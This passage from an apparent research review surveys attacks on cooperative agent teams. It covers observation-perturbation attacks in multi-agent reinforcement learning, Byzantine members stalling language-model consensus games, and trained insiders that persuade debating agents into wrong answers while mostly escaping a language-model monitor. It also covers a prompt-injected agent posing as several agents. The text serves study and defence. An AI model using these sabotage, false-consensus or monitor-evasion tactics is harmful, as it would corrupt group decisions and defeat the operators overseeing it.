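*Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2025) is the most direct test of induced disagreement. It assumes that agents can coordinate only if they receive consistent information. For example, soldiers who always attack the weakest enemy will fire at the same target if they agree on which enemy that is. An attacker who makes each soldier see a different enemy as the weakest can divide their fire, even though each soldier still follows its policy.

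They built two attacks on this idea. The attacker in the first, called Misalign, can read and alter the agents' observations, but never sees their actions, rewards or policies. It needs a way to measure disagreement. When agents share a world, the others' observations help to predict what any one of them sees. A neural network learns to make these predictions, and its average squared error serves as the measure:

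misalignment = (1/n) × Σ (what agent i observes − what the others' observations predict)²

Suppose three agents all place a target at position 10, and the network simply averages the other two agents' values. The misalignment is 0. If the attacker shifts every agent's value to 11, it is still 0, because they agree on the falsehood. If the attacker changes the values to 11, 10 and 9, the errors are 1.5, 0 and −1.5, and the misalignment is

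(2.25 + 0 + 2.25) / 3 = 1.5

The Misalign attack looks for small changes that make this number large.

The other attack, called Hadamard, is for an attacker who can add disturbances to agents' observations but can't read them. It therefore pushes each agent's observations in a direction perpendicular to those used for all the other agents. Opposite directions would drive two agents further apart, but three or more directions can't all be opposite to one another.

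#### How much performance fell

Andam and colleagues tested both attacks on 22 tasks: ten in which agents forage for food on a grid, six in which robots fetch shelves in a warehouse, and six StarCraft battles. They present most results as curves and give no average fall in performance, but for the foraging tasks they report how much longer the agents took under the Misalign attack. The table gives these increases when the attacker could change each number in an observation by up to 0.25, a middle value among those they tried.

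| Foraging task | Ordinary rules | All agents must collect food together |
|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 grid, full view | 76% | 189% |
| 8 × 8 grid, view of two squares | 44% | 152% |
| 10 × 10 grid, full view | 29% | 42% |
| 10 × 10 grid, view of two squares | 21% | 69% |

In every pair, the delay was longer when all the agents had to act at once. This fits the theory that disagreement causes the delay, although ordinary mistakes would also do more harm in a task that needs every agent. The longest delay was 286 per cent, under the largest disturbance. Small disturbances had little effect, and in one task the team finished about 10 per cent sooner.

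#### Disagreement or just noise?

Any disturbance makes observations less accurate, so an attack has to do more harm than random noise before the extra harm can be attributed to disagreement. Andam and colleagues tried five kinds of noise and used whichever did the most harm at each strength. The Hadamard attack is the fair one to compare with noise because it needs the same access. It consistently did more harm than noise in the foraging and warehouse tasks, but hardly more in three of the six StarCraft battles.

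A cleaner experiment would compare agents that all receive the same error with agents that receive different errors of the same size. The study did not include this comparison, but one of its five kinds of noise comes close to a shared error, because it drifts towards the same upward shift in every number that every agent sees. In the foraging and warehouse tasks, the Hadamard attack did more damage than the most harmful kind of noise, and therefore more than this near-shared error, even though it left almost half the numbers unchanged in the smaller foraging tasks. This is fair evidence that inconsistency matters in these two settings, beyond inaccuracy. The evidence from StarCraft is weaker.

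The Misalign attack did better there. In five of the six battles, and at many attack strengths, it beat an attack that first learns to imitate the agents from records of what they saw and did. In two battles it came close to an attacker with full access to the policies. Observations from 1,000 steps of play could be enough to prepare it. It worked poorly when agents saw so little of each other's surroundings that their observations were hard to predict.

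The attack also needed many victims, staying strong when it reached at least half the agents, whereas Lin and colleagues' attacker needed only one. Andam and colleagues applied the Hadamard disturbances to the agents whose observations the others predicted best. Compared with picking victims at random, this cut the team's return by a further 11.5 percentage points on average in foraging and by about 6 points in each of the other two settings. Deceiving the agents whose view the rest of the team shares seems to do the most damage.

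They assume that an attacker can alter the observations, and they leave detection and defence to later work. They compare the Misalign attacker to someone who intercepts messages, and the Hadamard attacker to someone who feeds false signals to a satellite-navigation receiver.

### Turning teammates' help against them

A team can often compensate for one bad agent, so newer attacks also target the teammates that compensate. In *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) disrupt one agent's actions, then those of the teammates that change their behaviour most in response. In StarCraft, these may be the soldiers that come to heal or guard the first victim. Attacking them did more harm than attacking the soldiers nearest to the victim.

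The table shows average win rates over six battles. The first column of figures is for teams trained with ordinary QMIX. The other columns are for teams that were also trained against an attack, either Wolfpack or an earlier attack that targets single agents.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Practised against single-agent attacks | Practised against Wolfpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7% | 97.0% | 99.4% |
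| Random | 78.6% | 87.8% | 95.9% |
| Single-agent | 69.6% | 87.5% | 93.6% |
| Wolfpack | 39.4% | 59.1% | 93.4% |

Training against Wolfpack helped teams against every attack in the table, but training against single-agent attacks gave much less protection against Wolfpack. These are averages, and results varied widely between battles. Under the Wolfpack attack, teams without either kind of training still won one battle 84 per cent of the time but another only 10 per cent of the time. The attacker also had more access than an outsider would, because it could replace agents' actions and see the team's own estimates of how good each action was.

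Some of the same researchers later attacked the links between agents. The attack by Lee, Kang and colleagues divides a team into two groups, stops one group from seeing the other, and changes actions so that neither group's behaviour depends much on the other's. Lee and colleagues report that teams trained under this attack held up better than earlier teams trained to be robust, even when some agents were missing. A team could need protection both from agents losing sight of each other and from the conflicting information that agents receive in Andam and colleagues' tests.

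*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an attack on agents trained with explicit limits on dangerous behaviour. The attacker disturbs what a few agents observe to make the team break those limits, and chooses the disturbances on the assumption that the remaining agents will respond as well as possible.

### Interfering while the team learns

All these attacks happen after training. In a preliminary draft, *Adversarial Attacks in Cooperative AI*, Fujimoto and Pedersen (2021) looked at attacks during training. They imagine a mediator who quietly amplifies a disagreement to sell something that gains value while negotiations are stalled.

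Fujimoto and Pedersen tested their attack in a small trading game. Each of two players holds one of 12 items and sends one of 12 signals to the other. Both then privately request a trade, which succeeds only if the requests match and describe the items they really hold. The training method maintains a shared "public belief", a set of probabilities for what each player holds, given everything both have seen. The attack disturbed these probabilities during training. After 1,000 rounds, nearly all undisturbed pairs played perfectly, but significantly fewer disturbed pairs did. The researchers trained each group only five times, and the attacker had full access to the players' policies.

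When agents learn by exchanging information with their neighbours, one adversarial agent can destabilise the whole group's learning, and a group with Byzantine members generally cannot learn the best policies, according to earlier studies described in *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Some defences discard extreme values before averaging, much as W-MSR does. Many of them also need the communication network to be (2F + 1)-robust, the same condition that LeBlanc and colleagues found sufficient for W-MSR, so replacing fixed rules with learning doesn't remove the need for a well-connected network.

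### Training agents to doubt their partners

Lin and colleagues suggested training each agent as if any of its partners might be an adversary. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), Li, Guo and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the minority-influence attack, argue that an agent with a fixed level of suspicion has to compromise, because an agent wary enough to resist a traitor cooperates badly with honest partners. Their agents instead update their suspicion as they play.

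In their model, each partner has a hidden type, cooperative or adversarial, which stays the same throughout a game. An agent starts with a probability for each type and revises it by Bayes' rule. Suppose a partner is equally likely to be honest or adversarial, and it retreats when it should advance. If an adversary would do this 60 per cent of the time and an honest partner 10 per cent, the probability that the partner is an adversary becomes

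(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.86

In practice, an agent doesn't know how often each type would retreat, so a neural network estimates the probability from what the agent has seen so far.

Li and colleagues proved that agents that update correctly do at least as well in the long run as agents that never update, even against the most harmful adversary. The proof assumes exact updating, which the neural network only approximates. The model also doesn't cover cases where an attacker takes over an honest agent halfway through a game. The tests included only one attacker at a time.

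The tests used a simple two-player game, a foraging task and a StarCraft battle of four soldiers against three. If one of the four is a traitor, the other three still face an equal number of opponents, so they can win if they aren't misled. The team in Lin and colleagues' study had no extra soldier.

In one failure of the older, fixed-suspicion method, a traitor exploited its teammates' trust by stepping forward as if to help. Two wounded teammates retreated, as they would have for an honest partner, which exposed a weaker teammate that died at once. Agents trained with the new method kept fighting effectively. Against the most harmful attackers, they did as well as agents that had been told which partner was the traitor.

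Across a wider range of disturbances, their average reward was 5.81 per cent higher than that of the comparison methods in the two-player game, 5.88 per cent higher in foraging and 25.45 per cent higher in StarCraft. With no attacker present, they cooperated about as well as an ordinary team. Training was harder, however, because developers have to train an adversary alongside the team and update it more often. Li and colleagues report that balancing the two learning rates took extensive tuning, and that the adversary's training could become unstable in the two-player game.

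Suspicion also creates a new vulnerability. In the example above, an honest partner retreats one time in ten. An attacker who can alter that partner's observations could make it retreat more often, which would give its teammates good statistical grounds for ignoring it.

Separate detectors face the same difficulty. *BARD-MARL* (Murimi, 2026) looked for Byzantine agents in simulated grids of traffic signals by examining each agent's behaviour and how much the other agents relied on it. Combining the two measures scored 0.982 on a grid of 100 signals under two kinds of attack, but 0.843 on a grid of 25 under another kind. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest agent, so at 0.843 it gets the order wrong about one time in six. A city that disconnected the most suspicious signals would sometimes disconnect honest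 ones.

### From games to fielded teams

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* lists drone swarms, voltage control in power grids and large networks of traffic signals among the uses of multi-agent reinforcement learning. The attacks described here took place in games and simulations, except for the one on ten robots in an indoor arena.

A few StarCraft battles are enough to refute the general claim that trained teams naturally absorb small inconsistencies, and they supply some of the experiments that Imani and Lan's argument lacked. In a game, researchers can also run the same task hundreds of times with and without an attack, which no power grid operator would allow.

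The percentages don't transfer as easily to other systems. A battle is either won or lost, so a team that starts only slightly ahead can go from winning nearly always to never winning. This happened to Lin and colleagues' team while it still earned almost half its usual reward. A traffic network that loses some efficiency has no equivalent point of defeat. The results also depend heavily on how much spare capacity the task's designers happened to provide.

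Another large unknown is how often attackers would obtain the access these attacks need. Some of the attackers read the victims' parameters, others practised against the victims in an accurate simulator, and Andam and colleagues' attackers could already alter what the agents saw. The experiments measure only what happens once an attacker has this access. None of the attack experiments included a human operator who might notice that half a swarm had gone the wrong way.

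In other respects, the games favor the defenders by imposing limits that a hijacked drone would not face. The StarCraft benchmark's rules prevent a traitor from shooting its teammates, and Li and colleagues turned off collisions in the foraging task so that the attacker could not block anyone's path.

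## Experiments in which language-model agents must agree on a value

Unlike the soldiers and robots in those simulations, language-model agents can discuss their disagreements and change their minds after reading each other's reasons. One might expect honest agents to settle most differences quickly and to notice a member that keeps obstructing agreement. Researchers have tested this with simple tasks in which the only difficulty is reaching agreement.

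### Why researchers chose a task with no right answer

If the payment group never settles a bill, the cause is hard to identify. The agents may have read conflicting records, one may have reasoned badly, or they may have had everything they needed and still failed to agree. To isolate the last problem, researchers give each agent an arbitrary number and ask the group to choose one. No number is better than another, so no agent has a reason to prefer its own. Berdoz and colleagues call this a "no-stake" setting.

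Such choices also occur in nature. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) gives the example of animals escaping a predator, which have to move together even if they know nothing about which direction is better.

The drawback is that any agreement counts as success, however the agents reach it. A group that always copied its first speaker would get a perfect score, but this habit would be dangerous in a group that checks bills.

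### The ETH Zurich game

Berdoz and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, published their experiment in March 2026. Each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. A round goes as follows:

1. Every agent sends all the others a number and a short explanation, and writes itself a private note about its strategy.
2. Every agent reads the round's numbers and votes to stop or continue.
3. If at least two-thirds of all agents vote to stop, the game ends. Otherwise another round begins, up to a limit of 50.

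The group reaches valid consensus if, when it stops, all honest agents hold the same number and at least one of them started with it. Stopping in any other state is a safety failure, and running out of rounds is a liveness failure.

A Byzantine agent can propose any number and give any reason for it, but it has to send everyone the same message and can't pose as another agent or suppress messages. These limits make it far weaker than the traitors in the Byzantine generals problem.

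The game is trivial for ordinary software. If everyone is honest, the rule "take the lowest number anyone proposed" ends it in two rounds. The researchers gave the agents no such rule and only asked each one to look at what most others were proposing and help the group converge.

In 600 games without any Byzantine members, agents running Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, two small open models from Alibaba, reached valid consensus only 41.6 per cent of the time. Most failures were timeouts. The larger model succeeded in 67.4 per cent of its games and the smaller one in 15.8 per cent. Groups of 4 succeeded in 46.6 per cent of games, and groups of 16 in 33.3 per cent.

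### What a warning costs

One version of the instructions said that Byzantine agents might be present. With the larger model, groups given this version reached valid consensus 59.1 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for the others, and took about twice as long to converge. None of these groups contained a Byzantine agent, so the difference came entirely from the wording.

Berdoz and colleagues describe the second version as leaving Byzantine agents out, but the instructions in their appendix assure the agents that everyone is honest. Part of the gap may therefore come from this reassurance, which no developer could honestly give about a group that outsiders can join. The version with the warning also gave conflicting rules for winning. According to one line, agents would win only if every agent proposed the same number, but according to another, only the honest agents had to.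 An agent that believed the first line and suspected that another agent was dishonest had some reason to hesitate.

Suspicion can also hurt much stronger models. In the game studied in *Four Bridges* (2026), one agent knows which room is fatal and can warn the others. In 79 runs where the warning was honest, Claude Opus 5 agents voiced doubts about it 84 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol agents 65 per cent. Across all models, 44 per cent of the doubters entered the fatal room, compared with 21 per cent of the rest. This is only a correlation, and agents may have doubted the warning because they were already confused about something else.

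An attacker might therefore do some harm by spreading a rumour that the group contains a traitor, even if it doesn't. Neither experiment tested a rumour that came from another agent.

### Adding traitors

Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four Byzantine members to eight honest agents that used the larger model, and ran 25 games for each number. Even one Byzantine member made the success rate collapse. The groups mostly ran out of time and rarely stopped in an invalid state.

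The voting rule helps explain this. A Byzantine member can vote to continue in every round. With one Byzantine member, the group has nine members and needs six votes to stop, so it can stop even if two of the eight honest agents don't vote to. With three, the group has eleven members and needs eight votes, so all eight honest agents must vote to stop in the same round. The researchers also told the Byzantine members that a timeout counted as a win. The experiment is good evidence that insiders can stall a group under this rule, but weak evidence about whether they could corrupt its decisions under a looser one. It also covered only one attacking strategy and one family of models.

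Groups can also fail to agree when there is no vote, however. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) checked whether all honest agents held the same number after a fixed number of rounds. Their 15 honest agents used Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. By the bound n ≥ 3f + 1, 15 honest agents could withstand seven Byzantine ones if they followed a suitable protocol, but two were often enough to prevent agreement.

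Anand and Pappas ran most conditions only ten times, so the exact rates are unreliable. With two attackers and the same randomness setting, agreement ranged from 10 to 70 per cent, and extra rounds had no consistent effect. The theorem guarantees that a working protocol exists, not that agents will find it themselves, so the failures don't contradict it.

### An insider trained to keep the others apart

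The Byzantine members in both studies improvised from written instructions, whereas Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persuasion from Within*, trained one. In their game, three honest agents and the trained insider start at random positions from 0 to 20 on a line. In each round, every agent writes a short message and chooses its next position. The honest agents succeed if all three reach the same position within ten rounds. The insider's position doesn't count and it has no vote to withhold, so it can do harm only by influencing the others.

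The honest agents used Qwen3.5-9B, another small open model. Their instructions made one stubborn, one suggestible and one neutral, so some disagreement was built in. The insider earned a reward when the honest agents failed to agree. It learned what to write and which position to take by practising against a model that imitated them.

Without an attacker, the honest agents agreed in 46 per cent of games. With the trained insider, they agreed in 14 per cent. Simpler disruptors did less harm:

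- With one that chose its positions at random, agreement was 30 per cent.
- With one that had instructions to obstruct but no training, it was 32 per cent.
- With one that always stood at the end of the line farther from the others, it was 24 per cent.

About two-thirds of the damage therefore required no learning. Ju and colleagues also trained an attacker that learned only which position to take and left the wording to a separate model. Agreement was 23 per cent with this attacker, which suggests that learning what to write accounted for most of the remaining damage.

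Agents still reached agreement less often under attack when they had more time. In groups of four to eight honest agents with 50 rounds, 34 to 38 per cent of attacked games ended in agreement, compared with 52 to 64 per cent of games without an attack.

#### The honest agents' model

Ju and colleagues used the same insider, without retraining it, against groups built on six other models. The table shows how often the honest agents agreed. The middle column gives the result for whichever of the three simple disruptors did the most harm.

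| Honest agents' model | No attacker | Worst simple disruptor | Trained insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B (used in training) | 46% | 24% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 96% | 44% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77% | 43% | 27% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 92% | 56% | 29% |
| Mistral-7B | 94% | 59% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 50% | 53% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 94% | 79% | 75% |

Groups that agree easily without an attacker can differ widely in how well they resist one. Qwen2.5-32B and Gemma-3-12B both agreed about 95 per cent of the time without an attacker, but the insider cut agreement to 21 per cent for Qwen and only to 75 per cent for Gemma. The largest model in the table had the biggest fall in agreement, so size didn't guarantee resistance either. It is unclear why Gemma held up against every attacker.

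#### The insider's place in the network

In the games described so far, every agent could receive messages from every other. Ju and colleagues also placed the insider in networks with five honest agents, where each agent received messages only from its direct neighbours. The group had 20 rounds to agree.

| Network | Insider's place | No attacker | With insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone linked | Linked to all five | 38.4% | 17.7% |
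| Star | Centre | 24.1% | 1.8% |
| Star | Outer point | 80.4% | 88.1% |
| Ring | Between two neighbours | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| Line | Middle | 12.9% | 2.5% |
| Line | End | 2.6% | 4.2% |

The insider did not reduce agreement when it had only one neighbour. It reduced agreement by the most percentage points when it could reach all five honest agents, but the groups started from very different levels of agreement. The insider eliminated more than four-fifths of the initial agreement when the agents formed a ring or when it was in the middle of a line, compared with about half when everyone was linked. Results also varied widely between batches of games.

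The star network produced both the highest rate of agreement and nearly the lowest, depending on where the insider was. When the insider was at an outer point, a stubborn honest agent was at the centre, and the others converged on its value because they could hear only that agent. When the insider was at the centre, the honest agents could communicate only through it, and they almost never agreed. A group with an orchestrator depends on the orchestrator in the same way.

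#### An earlier test with GPT-4o

Some of the same researchers had found a much smaller effect in May. In *Insider Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Consensus Systems*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the game with agents built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The agents agreed 95 per cent of the time without an attacker, 86 per cent with an insider that had only instructions, and 83 per cent with a trained insider. The trained insider was cruder than the later version because it chose a position and inserted it into a ready-made message.

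Each of these averages covers 500 games, so the fall from 95 per cent is clear, but the difference between the two attackers could be due to chance. The effect also varied with the agents' personalities. Groups of two stubborn agents and one neutral agent reached agreement more often when the trained insider was present (96 per cent) than when there was no attacker (82 per cent). Sun and colleagues call their results preliminary. The two papers don't show whether GPT-4o resists insiders better than smaller models, because they used different models and different attacks.

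### Telling sabotage from ordinary failure

A group that often fails without an attacker gives an attacker good cover. Suppose that one group in a hundred contains a trained insider, and an operator sees a group fail to agree. With Qwen3.5-9B, groups fail 54 per cent of the time without an insider and 86 per cent with one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this group contains an insider is

(0.01 × 0.86) / (0.01 × 0.86 + 0.99 × 0.54) = 0.016

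The operator has learned almost nothing, because the probability was already 0.01. Groups using Qwen2.5-32B fail only 4.5 per cent of the time without an insider and 79 per cent with one, so the same observation is far more informative:

(0.01 × 0.79) / (0.01 × 0.79 + 0.99 × 0.045) = 0.15

Even then, the operator would usually be wrong to blame an insider for a single failure, but would have good reason to investigate it. Making honest groups more reliable therefore makes sabotage easier to notice.

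Low baselines also limit the experiments. Groups using Qwen3-8B agreed so rarely in the ETH Zurich game that an attacker would have had little agreement to prevent. The best evidence that an insider can prevent agreement comes from the models that nearly always agreed without one. Five of the six additional models that Ju and colleagues tested agreed more than 92 per cent of the time without an insider, so the 46 per cent in their main experiment is not typical of the game.

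### Whether stronger models do better

Apart from GPT-4o, the models in these agreement games have between 3 and 32 billion parameters and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. When all agents are honest, stronger models generally agree much more easily. Grötschla, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *AgentsNet*, asked networks of 4 to 16 agents to agree on either 0 or 1 by exchanging messages with their neighbours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash always succeeded, and GPT-4.1 mini succeeded 99 per cent of the time, but Llama 4 Scout did so only 67 per cent of the time. Agreeing on one of two values is easier than agreeing on one of 51, but all these models were more than a year old by late 2026. *A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) described groups of GPT-5.4-Mini and Claude Opus 4.8 agents that reached consensus after 9 and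 11 rounds.

De Marzo and colleagues traced the difference between models to how strongly agents follow the majority. In their experiment, agents choose between two equivalent options, A and B, and reconsider one at a time after seeing everyone else's choice. If m is the share of agents that favour A minus the share that favour B, the probability that an agent chooses A is roughly

P = ½ × (1 + tanh(βm))

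The number β, called the majority force, depends on the model and the size of the group. If 30 of 50 agents favour A, m is 0.2. An agent with β = 1 then chooses A about 60 per cent of the time, which maintains the existing split. With β = 4, it chooses A about 83 per cent of the time, and the majority grows.

They estimate that a group of 50 needs a β of about 2 to agree fully, and a group of 1,000 needs about 3.5. But for most models β falls as the group grows, so each of these models has a group size beyond which agreement becomes very unlikely. This may help explain why larger groups did worse in the ETH Zurich study. At 50 agents, groups using Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always agreed, while those using Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo never did. The final study, published in August 2026, covered ten models and put the limit at about 30 agents for simpler models and 1,000 for the strongest,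 according to AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*. A single traitor should find it hard to stop agents that follow the majority so strongly from agreeing, although the study didn't include a traitor.

#### Agreement when members want different things

Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, a model much closer to the frontier, on a harder task. Thirty-six agents had to agree on red or blue within 50 rounds. Half preferred red, half preferred blue, and none was malicious. Each agent earned £0.20 if the group chose its preferred colour, £0.15 if the group chose the other, and nothing if the group failed to agree.

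Groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents agreed in 129 of 180 games. Six older open models agreed in 165 of 2,160, mostly when agents could send messages to the whole network, which GPT-5.6 Sol agents never could. Under the same conditions as GPT-5.6 Sol, the open models agreed in 2 of 1,080 games. GPT-5.6 Sol agents gave way to the majority more readily, and they passed on what they knew about more distant parts of the network.

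Of GPT-5.6 Sol's 51 failures, 42 came in networks of nine tight clusters of four agents, with few links between clusters. Groups in these networks agreed in 18 of 30 games when neighbours could exchange messages, and in none of 30 when they could see only each other's colours. An agent that follows the majority of its neighbours mostly follows its own cluster, so different clusters can settle on different colours and stay there. LeBlanc and colleagues' two camps became stuck in a similar way. An attacker who could cut communication between clusters might therefore be able to stall even a capable group without persuading any agent.

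#### Strong models with a traitor

None of these tests of stronger models included an attacker, so they don't show whether the ETH Zurich result would hold with a frontier model. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026) did add deceivers, but to a coordination game with stakes, in which agents exchange messages, choose whether to cooperate, and get the highest payoff only if everyone does. Nearly all honest agents cooperated in the first round. When one member promised to cooperate and then didn't, the honest agents' cooperation rate settled at around 30 to 40 per cent. With two such members, it fell to 23 per cent by the second round.

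Giving up was reasonable in that game, because a single defector prevents anyone from getting the highest payoff. In the ETH Zurich games, and in the games by Ju and colleagues in which all agents could hear each other, the honest agents could have agreed without the traitor's help if they had known whom to ignore.

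## Experiments on debate, majority votes and trust in peers

The agreement games had no right answer, so an attacker's main option was to stop the group from agreeing. When a question does have a right answer, an attacker may instead want the group to agree on a wrong one. Researchers have mostly studied this through multi-agent debate, a method that Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 to improve language models' reasoning.

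### How a correct majority can turn

Agents in a debate first answer alone, then revise their answers over a set number of rounds before they vote. As *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) sets it out, agent i's answer in round t depends on three things:

answer(i, t) = model_i(question, others' answers in round t − 1, own answer in round t − 1)

After the first round, agents in this kind of debate receive no new evidence, only each other's arguments.

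Suppose the payment group, including its audit agent, debates a bill with a forged account number. The audit agent is an insider. The other three agents start with the correct answer, "refuse".

| | Orders agent | Supplier agent | Ledger agent | Audit agent | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve | 3–1 to refuse |
| After one exchange | approve | refuse | refuse | approve | 2–2 |
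| After two exchanges | approve | refuse | approve | approve | 3–1 to approve |

The insider confidently explains that the supplier has changed banks. The orders agent has no bank records, so it gives way. The ledger agent then sees two colleagues in favour of paying and one against, and it joins the majority. Only the supplier agent, which can check the register, still objects. The insider had to persuade only one agent directly. If the company had counted the agents' first answers, it would have refused the bill.

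### What debate adds when everyone is honest

Voting can improve accuracy without any discussion. If 11 independent agents each have a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly between two options, their majority is right 75 per cent of the time. *Debate or Vote* (2025) proves more generally that if each voter is even slightly more likely to choose the correct answer than any other, the chance that the majority vote selects it approaches 1 as the number of independent voters grows.

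The same work models debate as a process in which agents update their beliefs by counting their peers' answers. In this model, the agents' expected accuracy stays the same from round to round, because agents adopt right and wrong answers in proportion to how common those answers already are. An insider would change that by pushing the others towards the same answer every round and never updating its own beliefs, like the member that drags a plain average towards its own value.

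*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) describes a rival theory by Hu and colleagues (2025), which gives conditions under which debate beats the first vote. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), debate among three agents improved on the first vote's accuracy by only about one percentage point with Qwen and Gemma models, and the result for Llama was inconclusive. Debate also made the agents' decisions more dependent on one another, so three matching answers are weaker evidence after a debate than before it.

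Debate can do harm even without an attacker. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* found that accuracy could fall over the rounds, even when stronger models outnumbered weaker ones, because agents often gave up correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. More accurate agents are also not necessarily more influential. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, three models debated what was wrong with plants in photographs. Grok-4.20 was one of the less accurate models and changed its verdict in only 1.3 per cent of cases, yet a Qwen model cited Grok's reasoning 324 times when changing its own verdict.

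### Attacks on debates

Much later work builds on an experiment in *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues, 2024). Two honest agents and one adversary answered multiple-choice questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medicine and law. The adversary had a wrong answer to defend. Over three rounds, including the initial answers, the adversary generally cut the group's accuracy by 10 to almost 40 per cent.

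The adversary caused part of that fall without persuading anyone, because it also had a vote. Both honest agents then had to be right for the majority to be right, as in the payment group with an insider. If each honest agent is independently right 70 per cent of the time on a question with two options, replacing one of three honest voters with an adversary cuts the majority's accuracy from 78 to 49 per cent.

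The change from the first round to the last is a better measure of persuasion. Groups using GPT-3.5 lost 20 to 30 percentage points during the debate, depending on the subject. Groups using GPT-4o ranged from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 9, and their agents agreed with the adversary less at the end than at the start.

Agents that had switched to the wrong answer did not switch back, even in tests of up to nine rounds. Larger groups were more accurate overall, but their accuracy fell by a similar proportion from round to round. Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues (2026), in *When Collaboration Fails*, reported losses in a similar range, from 10 to 40 per cent.

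#### One agent that looks like several

In *MAD-SPEAR*, Cui and Du (2025) targeted agents' tendency to conform. They used prompt injection to take over one agent in a group of four and made its output look like the work of several agents (Sybil identities) that all supported the same wrong answer. Accuracy fell from 100 to 26.67 per cent on one set of mathematics problems, and from 86.67 to 46.67 per cent on questions about logical fallacies. The honest agents also kept rechecking their work, and on the hardest problems the group produced more than three times as much text as usual.

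All four percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may be based on as few as 15 questions. The hijacked agent was the one built on DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, while the group's other model was conventional. Without an attack, mixed groups scored about 56 per cent higher in mathematics than groups that used only the conventional model, so some of the damage probably came from losing the strongest member's help. In a group built on a single model, where this explanation doesn't apply, accuracy on logical fallacies fell from 94 to 78 per cent.

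#### A trained persuader

Ju and colleagues, who trained an insider to keep agents from agreeing in the number game, also trained one for debate. It debated 400 exam questions with three honest Qwen3.5-9B agents, and the researchers repeated the whole set three times. Only the honest agents' answers counted, so the insider could do harm only by getting them to change their answers. They also ran earlier attacks on the same questions for comparison. A separate language model read each transcript and tried to identify the insider.

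| Attack | Honest agents' accuracy | Debates in which the monitor named the insider |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | – |
| The 2024 attack, in its improved form | 57.8% | 27.1% |
| Kraidia and colleagues' attack | 56.4% | 30.0% |
| Strongest earlier attack | 42.8% | 58.7% |
| New trained insider | 25.4% | 13.0% |

The monitor accused somebody in 20.5 per cent of the debates with no insider, so an operator would have little reason to trust its accusations.

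Training mattered far more than in the number game. An untrained copy of the insider's model, without the planning that helped the full attack choose its messages, reduced accuracy only to 61.0 per cent, a drop less than a fifth as large as the full attack's. The trained insider learned, among other things, to claim that the group had already agreed on its answer. Its model was less than half the size of its victims', so an attacker doesn't need a stronger model than the group it joins. The attack did similar damage on four sets of questions that the insider had not trained on.

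However, all three honest agents ran on the same small model, and Ju and colleagues did not test debates between different models. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), adding an honest agent from another model family reduced the damage in every setting. Reasoning models may also be harder to persuade. *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025) found that they held their initial beliefs more firmly, but became much more persuasive when others could read their reasoning. A hijacked reasoning model could therefore be dangerous to the agents working with it.

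Average losses can also be much smaller than in these debates. *Among Us* (2026) tested systems of collaborating models on ten datasets and found that malicious models lowered performance by 7.12 per cent on reasoning tasks and 7.94 per cent on safety tasks.

### What agents say and what they answer in private

In *Believed but Not Said*, Huang, Zou and colleagues (2026) followed both the public discussion and the agents' private answers, since a final vote doesn't show how an attack spread. Ten agents discussed a factual question for 16 rounds, while zero, one or three attackers repeated the same plausible falsehood. After every round, the researchers asked each honest agent the question separately and hid its reply from the others. The experiment used six models and three sets of questions.

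Without an attacker, only 0.6 per cent of honest agents ended with the false answer in private. One attacker raised this to 44.8 per cent, and three raised it to 60.5 per cent. Having other honest agents in the group gave little protection. An honest agent talking only to an attacker ended with the false answer 45.6 per cent of the time, compared with 39.3 per cent for honest agents in the group of ten on the same questions. This difference could be due to chance.

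#### Hidden agreement with a falsehood

Much of the damage did not show in the transcript. With three attackers present, honest agents privately gave the false answer in 51.6 per cent of the turns that followed an attacker's message, but publicly endorsed it in only 19.7 per cent. They usually hedged or ignored the claim instead. The psychologist Solomon Asch observed that people under pressure from a majority tend to do the reverse, agreeing aloud while keeping their own opinion. An operator who looked only for public endorsements would have missed about two thirds of the turns in which an agent privately held the false answer.

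These private answers may not be the agents' "beliefs", because the agents could still see the recent discussion when they answered and might have just summarised it. Huang and colleagues checked this by returning to the saved transcripts and explicitly asking each agent for its own view. The share with the false answer fell only from 58.8 to 53.1 per cent. The size of the gap between public and private answers is less certain, because a language model labelled the public statements and may have missed indirect endorsements.

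#### How honest agents spread the claim

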